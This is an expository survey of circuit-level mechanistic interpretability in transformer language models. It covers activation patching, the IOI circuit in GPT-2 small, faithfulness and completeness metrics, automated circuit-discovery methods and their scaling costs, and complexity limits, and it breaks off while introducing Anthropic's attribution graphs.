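# Circuit-Level Interpretability in Large Models: Limits of Scale, Problems of Validation, and Use in Audits

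## What a circuit is and what it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. Testing the finished network from outside shows how it behaves on the inputs that someone thought to try, but not how it produces that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap matters most when a safety claim has to hold beyond the tested inputs.

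A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researcher who proposes it, carries out one behaviour. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and the circuit for it has 26 components.

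### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Layers then add to that vector one after another. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and each layer takes as input the sum of what the earlier layers have added.

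Two kinds of part write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token it computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one (how much it "attends" to them), and it adds a transformed mixture of what it finds there to the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer work independently and their outputs simply add up. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back into the stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer L is

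h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output)

where h(0) is the initial token vector. At the end the model converts the stream at the last position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

Because each part adds its output to the residual stream, a head in an early layer can directly affect every part in the layers above it. Researchers can therefore treat the model as a computational graph, with parts as nodes and the direct connections between them as edges. They choose how finely to divide it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) list the options in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*: whole heads and MLPs, the separate inputs of each head, individual neurons, or a node for every part at every token position. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and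 12 MLPs, yet the graph they searched had about 32,000 edges.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour, so calling a subgraph a circuit is a causal claim. Matching the model's output is too weak a requirement by itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal definition that requires little more than a causal graph with the same output as the model on the task, and points out that every model then has a trivial circuit, a single node containing the whole model. For a circuit to be useful, researchers must also claim that its parts produce the behaviour and that the rest of the model has little effect on it, and usually specify what each part does.

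### Testing the claim by intervention

Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier on the activations of one head and finds that it can predict the recipient's name. The name is evidently there to read. Whether anything later in the model uses it is another matter. Information in the residual stream stays until some layer removes it, so the name may be legible in many places that have no effect on the answer. To find out, the researcher has to change something and watch the output. Two prompts are enough to show how:

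- A: "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- B: "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher runs prompt A but replaces the head's activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. The choice of replacement affects the measured score. If Mary's lead over John in the logits shrinks, the head was contributing to it. But ablation removes all the information in the head's activation, which can include many things at once, such as that the text is English, that a name should come next, and which name it is.

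Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs: one on prompt A, one on prompt B, and a third on B with the head's activation replaced by the one saved from A. This leaves everything the two prompts share unchanged. If the answer shifts from John towards Mary, the head carries information about who is giving and who is receiving.

Copying activations in only one direction can miss real parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying from the good prompt into the altered one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the answer needs two heads together, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one does damage. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the answer back,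 but breaking only one has no effect.

The result is only about the difference between the two prompts. In a third prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", the recipient is now John, but it is still the first name in the sentence, as in prompt A. A head that carries only the recipient's position would give the same signal for prompt A and this one, so patching between them would not reveal it.

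### The IOI circuit, found by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built a large set of such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the recipient's logit minus the subject's. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

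They worked backwards from the output with a variant called path patching. It changes a head's activation only along its direct routes to a chosen target and holds the other heads fixed, which separates a head's direct effect from effects that run through other heads. The replacement activations came from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious recipient. First they looked for heads that directly move the logits, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on down. The search gave seven groups. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

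| Group | Heads | Role when the second "John" is the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
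| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and push their logits down |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

In effect, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Each role needed its own evidence. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in activations from sentences that reversed one kind of information at a time. The position of the first "John" mattered more than twice as much as the name itself. When both were reversed, the model preferred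 the wrong name by 3.16 logits, nearly as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads increased their contributions. This self-repair means that a weak response to ablation does not prove that a part is unimportant.

The circuit also deliberately leaves out the MLPs, which stayed active in every experiment. Ablating most of them one at a time did little harm, but ablating all of those after the first layer together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so they do something essential that the circuit does not describe.

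A further check used sentences outside the original set. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. The rate was 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the subject again instead. I think this is the paper's most persuasive result, though its authors concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

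### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria that the field still uses. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure it on a scale with two fixed points:

F = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

Here m is the average task score with only the named parts left intact, whether those are the circuit, nothing, or the full model. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the model with everything ablated scores 0.5, and the circuit scores 3.3. Then F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the score lost by ablating everything. F can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

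The IOI circuit's well-known figure of 87% is a different measure. It is the circuit's logit difference as a share of the full model's, without subtracting the score that remains when everything is ablated. Both measures are averages, so they can hide failures on rare cases. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests the IOI circuit on the model's mistakes, which occurred on 225 of 26,000 held-out prompts. A circuit could fail to reproduce the model's error on all 225, and its average would barely change.

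Completeness means that the circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. If a model has two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which is enough, a circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. The test is to ablate the same set of parts in both the circuit and the full model and compare the scores. If the full model scores much higher, the circuit is missing something. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common. Marks and colleagues use a test that needs less computation, in which they ablate only the circuit and check whether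 the behaviour disappears.

Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary components. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. Every head passed this test, though some only narrowly. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 8.10 as well cut the score from 1.01 to 0.24. For backup head 9.0, the largest drop they found was from 0.45 to 0.41.

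A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, scored about as well on faithfulness. Random ablations quickly showed that it was incomplete, which the faithfulness score alone could not have shown.

### From neurons to features

Attention heads and neurons are convenient nodes because the architecture already defines them, but they often don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and a reader can't tell from a circuit that includes it which of its meanings is involved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads have the same problem.

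The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference only when several features are active together, so rare features can share dimensions with little interference. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

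If concepts correspond to directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained for this purpose. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one input. It requires no labels, only recorded activations. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, using 8 billion activation samples. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar single neuron responded to a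 mixture of non-English languages.

Features can then serve as the nodes of a circuit. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small open model, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features. An autoencoder never reconstructs its input exactly, and Marks and colleagues kept the leftover errors, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance, as nodes in the circuit. Each error node was a whole vector with no interpretation attached, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit the researchers labelled by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

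Anyone who relies on a circuit, whatever its nodes, needs to know whether it can be found, whether it is true, and whether it covers enough. Wang and colleagues traced theirs by hand in a model that was small even in 2022. In a brief look at the next size up, GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names at all. Programs can now do much of the patching, but the computation required grows with the graph. A good score does not establish that a circuit is true, since the 13-head circuit scored well despite being incomplete. As for coverage, the IOI circuit explains one token, in sentences from 15 templates, with the MLPs left out, whereas the behaviours that worry a safety auditor may unfold over thousands of tokens in situations that nobody has written a template for.

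## Searching for a circuit as the model grows

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by choosing at each stage which heads to patch next. A program can make these choices instead, but it needs a complete list of the edges to search. The list is long because each attention head has three separate inputs, called the query, key and value. The match between the query at the current token and the key at each token the head can attend to determines how much attention the head gives that token. The value is the content the head copies. Every earlier part of the model can affect all three inputs, so each part has three edges into the head.

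GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Counting layers from zero, the parts that have written to the residual stream before layer l are the initial token vector and 13 more for each earlier layer, or 1 + 13l in total. Each head in layer l has three edges from every one of these. The MLP has one edge from each of them and one from each of the 12 heads in its own layer. The output has one edge from every part of the model. The total is

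31,320 (into heads) + 1,014 (into MLPs) + 157 (into the output) = 32,491

Any subset of these edges could be the circuit, which makes 2^32,491 candidates, or about 10^9,781. The same count for larger models gives:

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Heads | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 144 | 32,491 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1,592,881 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 39,667,961 |

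The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, so Chinchilla, with 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, has 1,221 times as many edges. The table treats every head as having its own keys and values, but many recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B, share them within groups of heads. With groups of eight, the 80-layer model would have about 16.7 million edges.

Using features as nodes makes the graph far bigger. If two neighbouring layers have 16,384 features each, there are about 268 million possible connections between those two layers alone.

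### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, altered prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. The program stores the activations from the altered prompts, then starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces what passes along the edge with the stored activation. It then measures how far the model's predictions have moved, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The program removes the edge permanently if

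D(full model, circuit without the edge) − D(full model, circuit with the edge) < τ

and otherwise puts it back. Conmy and colleagues tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The search tests each edge separately, and each test runs the model on the whole set of prompts. Chinchilla would need 39.7 million runs, which would take 459 days at one second each. Each run also takes more computation, since Chinchilla has about 565 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. If the computation per run grows in proportion, the whole search needs nearly 700,000 times as much computation as it does for GPT-2 small.

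ACDC also tests each edge only once. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, the program removes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other, so the circuit it finds is incomplete. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of testing changed their results.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate tests with an estimate from calculus. Let a be an activation on the original prompt, a′ the same activation on the altered prompt, and m the task score. If the score responds to the activation along a straight line, the effect of swapping one for the other is

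effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The derivative ∂m/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. For an edge from part u to part v, the formula uses the change in u's output and the gradient at v's input:

effect of edge u→v ≈ (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂m/∂(input to v)

The saving comes from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, which gives the gradient at every point in the network in a single backward pass. A researcher runs one forward pass on each prompt in a pair and one backward pass, then scores all the edges with simple multiplication. This edge version is called edge attribution patching (EAP). It needs three passes per pair of prompts, whether the model has 32,491 edges or 39.7 million.

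The drawback is the straight-line assumption, which fails badly where the network's response levels off. Suppose an activation of 6 passes through an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the altered prompt changes the activation to −6. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the formula predicts a fall of only 0.03. Similarly, when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the edge that controls its attention can look unimportant.

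EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the example, five evenly spaced points between 6 and −6 have an average slope of 0.084, which predicts a fall of 1.00, almost exactly right. In practice, EAP-IG usually blends the two prompts at the model's input and computes the activations from that blend, so the correction for any one edge is less exact than it is here. It also needs a forward and backward pass for each point, so five points take about five times as much computation as one.

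Both versions handle redundancy poorly because they estimate the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the model stays intact. If two edges can each do the same job, both may score near zero and the search may drop both, whereas ACDC would have kept one.

The researcher still has to turn the scores into a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. The researcher averages each edge's score over all the prompts, then takes the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a chosen faithfulness, generally at least 80%. The faithfulness check uses real ablation, so it at least partly reveals errors in the approximation. If the estimates were poor, the circuit will either fall short of the target or need a great many edges to reach it.

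### Learning which edges to keep

A third approach gives each edge an adjustable gate z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

z · a + (1 − z) · a′

so an open gate passes the original activation and a closed one passes the altered activation. Training adjusts all the gates together to keep the model's predictions close to the originals, with a penalty for every gate left open. At the end the researcher rounds each gate to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method, subnetwork probing, to work this way, though their gates were on the model's parts.

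Training adjusts the gates together, so it can detect that two edges matter jointly even if neither matters much alone. It also optimises faithfulness directly. However, every training step needs a backward pass, and the search can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so a different starting point may give a different circuit. Rounding the gates also adds error, since a gate that worked at 0.6 may not work at 1. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that one such method has been scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion parameters. They note that it needs a gate for every candidate edge, which becomes impractical once the nodes are features.

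Their own method, CircuitLasso, published in June 2026, drops interventions altogether. The researcher runs the model on many inputs and records the activations. A regression then predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components:

xⱼ ≈ A₁ⱼx₁ + A₂ⱼx₂ + …

with a penalty λ on the total size of the coefficients A. This penalty, known as the lasso, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the ones that remain are the edges of the circuit. The model's fixed order of computation settles the direction of each edge. The method needs one forward pass per input and no backward passes.

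The regression can be large, with about 34 billion coefficients for a model that has 32 layers, two recorded locations per layer, and 4,096 neurons at each location. Yin and colleagues give conditions under which it still takes less compute than EAP-IG. One condition is that prompts exceed a minimum length, which depends on the model's shape and on how precisely the regression must be solved. If their bounds are treated as the actual amounts of compute, the minimum for such a model is about nine tokens at a tolerance of 0.01 and about 90 tokens at a tolerance of 0.0001. Their comparison counts only one backward pass per input for EAP-IG, so using several gradient points would favor the regression further.

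CircuitLasso does not test causation. An edge means that one activation helps to predict another, and two components can rise and fall together because both depend on a third that nobody recorded. Yin and colleagues aim to recover the "dependency skeleton" (which components influence which) and do not try to measure the causal effect of each edge. They also concede that their linear equations only approximate a transformer. A nonlinear version gave similar skeletons but took more computation. This gives some support to the linear approximation but does not make up for the missing interventions. A circuit found this way is best treated as a shortlist for patching that takes little computation to produce.

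### Scoring a search method

These methods are easiest to compare on models whose circuits are already known. Tracr makes such models by compiling a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Conmy and colleagues used two of them, one that reverses a list and one that tracks what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". They treated the search as classifying each edge as inside or outside the true circuit, and measured how well each method separated the two groups over a range of thresholds.

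The results depended heavily on the choice of ablation. ACDC did poorly on both Tracr models when it replaced activations with those from altered inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it replaced them with zeros. Nobody knows the true circuits in trained language models, so Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's output with circuits that people had found by hand. On IOI and the number task, ACDC beat subnetwork probing and a method that ranks heads by importance. But the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard. The IOI circuit leaves out the MLPs, so a search that correctly included one would score lower.

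Compiled weights also look very little like trained ones. InterpBench, a later collection, addresses this by training small transformers to follow a known circuit, so that their weights are closer to those of an ordinary model. Yin and colleagues used 16 of its synthetic cases and an IOI task, and counted the edges that differed between the recovered circuit and the true one. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG and much faster. This is good evidence that the shortcut works on small models built around a clean circuit, but it doesn't establish whether large models trained on ordinary text contain circuits that clean.

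For larger models, researchers mostly rely on faithfulness. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, covers four tasks and five models: an InterpBench model, GPT-2 small, and three open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the edges to the whole model. Using a range of sizes prevents a method from scoring well just because someone picked a favourable cutoff.

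The benchmark computes two scores from the resulting curve. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that preserve or raise the task score. The second is the distance between the curve and 1, which increases when a circuit does better or worse than the full model. For example, dropping the negative name movers can improve the first score while making the circuit a worse description of the model.

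In the original 2025 comparison, attribution methods and learned masks did best. Later that year the benchmark's organisers ran a shared task for research groups to improve on those results. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered combinations of existing methods. They merged the edge scores from several methods, for example by averaging them, and also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for learning a mask. Both approaches improved on the individual methods, and the best results came from an average that included the mask. So the quick attribution estimates and the slower mask search seem to make somewhat different mistakes. The leaderboard is still open, but it ranks methods only by how well they find a subgraph that behaves like the model.

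### What complexity theory rules out

These methods are all heuristics that don't guarantee the smallest circuit, and there are mathematical reasons to think no fast method could guarantee it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard various circuit-finding problems are in MLPs. The results are also relevant to transformers, since transformers contain MLPs.

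Researchers can easily check whether a proposed circuit gives the same output as the whole network on one input, because they only have to run it. Deciding whether any such circuit exists below a given size is NP-hard. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

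Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, and this version of the problem is closest to what a safety auditor would like to know. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because it may fail on just one of the possible inputs. Some of these problems are in a higher complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ.

Adolfi and colleagues found that restricting the problem to networks with few layers, or to small circuits, often doesn't make it easier, and neither does accepting an approximate answer for many of the problems. The result for restricted networks depends on a second assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity, k, is small, because the running time has the form f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input and the power c doesn't depend on k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares two problems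 on networks of points and lines. In the first, the task is to choose k points that touch every line, which takes about 2ᵏ steps times a fixed power of n. In the second, the task is to find k points that are all connected to one another, and trying every set takes about nᵏ steps. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2ᵏ is about a thousand, while nᵏ is 10³⁰. FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that problems like the second can't be solved in time f(k) · nᶜ. Several circuit-finding problems are at least as hard as the second.

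These results still stand after OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Adolfi and colleagues state them under the assumptions P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], and refuting ETH disproves neither. ETH held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic puzzle with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so its running time is still far from a fixed power of n. P versus NP remains open.

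The second assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], has lost some support. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that if FPT equalled W[1], 3-SAT would have an algorithm faster than ETH allowed. While people believed ETH, that was a reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. That argument no longer works, but nobody has shown that the assumption is false. Molter uses it to rebuild some of the results that had depended on ETH.

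NP-hardness may matter less in practice because it describes the worst case. No fast method works on every network, but a trained language model may be nothing like the networks on which fast methods fail. Programs solve large instances of NP-hard scheduling and logic problems every day by exploiting structure in those instances. Researchers also accept less than the formal problem requires, such as 80% faithfulness on a sample of prompts and a circuit that is reasonably small.

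Adolfi and colleagues identify easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. A researcher could remove a network's neurons in a fixed order until none are left. The full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron changes the answer. The researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which would take only about 20 tests in a network with a million neurons. The circuit left just before that removal may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

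The hardness results limit what a failed search can prove. If a program looks for a small circuit behind some behaviour and finds none, one may still exist. A circuit that it does find may also be much larger than necessary.

### The Chinchilla study

The best-known early attempt to apply circuit analysis to a large model used manual methods, before most of the programs above had been tried on anything bigger than GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, then one of DeepMind's largest language models, answers multiple-choice questions. It covers how the model finds the letter next to the right answer once it knows that answer, but not how it knows the answer.

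The tools for locating components worked. The researchers measured what each head and MLP contributed directly to the logits, looked at where the heads attended, and patched activations. Wang and colleagues had used similar methods in a model with under 1% as many parameters. The researchers found a small set of heads and MLPs that produced the answer. Some were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output.

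Explaining how those heads recognise the right letter was harder. For ordinary questions, the researchers could compress the heads' queries, keys and values into a few dimensions without losing performance. Those dimensions seemed partly to represent an item's place in a list, such as "the second option". If the heads relied only on list position, they should work just as well when unfamiliar labels replace A, B, C and D. The explanation held only partly with randomised labels, and the researchers couldn't say what else the heads were using.

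Faster searches don't remove this difficulty, and large models can make it worse. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 80,000 by the count above. ACDC's circuit for the number task had 68 edges, few enough for a person to go through one at a time.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

Every search described so far returns one circuit for a whole set of prompts. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. The usual procedure can't detect when that assumption is false, because it averages each edge's score over the whole set. In May 2026 Rai and colleagues tested what happens in that case.

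They began with tasks that clearly use different mechanisms. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). Another was entity binding, in which the model sees a list of objects and boxes and has to say what is in a particular box. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The researchers then mixed the two sets of prompts half and half and ran the same search:

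| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, and its scores gave no indication that it combined two mechanisms. The evidence for this came from comparing its edges with those of the two separate circuits. About 28% of its edges appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who had started from the mixed prompts would not have had the separate circuits needed for this comparison.

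The same thing can happen within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, such as by changing the number of people in an IOI sentence or turning active sentences into passive ones. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

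The researchers counted a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness was larger than they would expect from random variation, which can be quite a small loss. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, it may just be that one variant needs everything the other does and a little more. The seven cases where transfer failed in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms. They occurred only in IOI and entity binding, not in the addition task or the fourth task, which was completing a repeated sequence.

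Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, the circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about that object but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. The circuits for the first and eighth objects also shared fewer edges than circuits for neighbouring positions did. An auditor who had tested only short lists would have missed this drop in faithfulness.

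Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Attribution methods already score every edge on every prompt, but they normally average those scores across prompts. Rai and colleagues instead group prompts with similar edge scores, then use the usual methods to find a circuit for each group. The grouping doesn't use labels showing which variant a prompt came from. The resulting circuits differed in which prompts they explained well, so the groups reflect some real difference in how the model behaves.

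It is less certain that each group corresponds to one mechanism. The fingerprints come from the same approximate scores as the circuits, and prompts with similar wording may get similar scores for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. Rai and colleagues call the groups hypotheses to be tested.

Two other lines of work narrow what a single circuit has to cover. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) lets an edge belong to the circuit at some token positions and not at others. In the IOI sentence, the duplicate token heads matter at the second "John", and a search that ignores position can't record that. To compare sentences of different lengths, the researchers label stretches of text that play the same role in each. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) has a still narrower target, the circuit behind the model's answer to a single prompt. This avoids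 averaging over different mechanisms, but it gives no evidence about other prompts. Attribution graphs, which several laboratories now use on much larger models, have the same limitation.

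## Tracing computation in production models with attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how features inside a language model led to one token of output on one prompt. Anthropic introduced the current method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. Unlike a circuit found by ACDC, an attribution graph needs only one prompt and has many nodes that a researcher can interpret. But it describes a substitute for the model, so researchers have to check separately that the model itself works the same way.

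### Building the substitute

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features but leaves the model's computation unchanged. To trace one feature's effect on another several layers later, a researcher still has to go through the MLPs in between, where nonlinear neurons mix features together. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output using a few active features, so the researcher can replace the MLP with it and avoid this problem.

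If each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept keeps reappearing. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) explains that such transcoders tend to rediscover a persistent feature at every layer, which fills the graph with near-copies. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

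a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) holds the feature activations, ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output, and E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in the first layer.

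The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the production model, had 30 million, with 235 active. It was clearly the less accurate substitute, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's transcoder.

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens by testing only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. It is still too low for anyone to explain the original model by studying the replacement alone.

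### A graph for one prompt

The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and how much layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, and hold those values fixed. At each layer and token position, they also add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The resulting local replacement model exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt. This agreement is no evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder with random features would also match once its errors were added back.

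Fixing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

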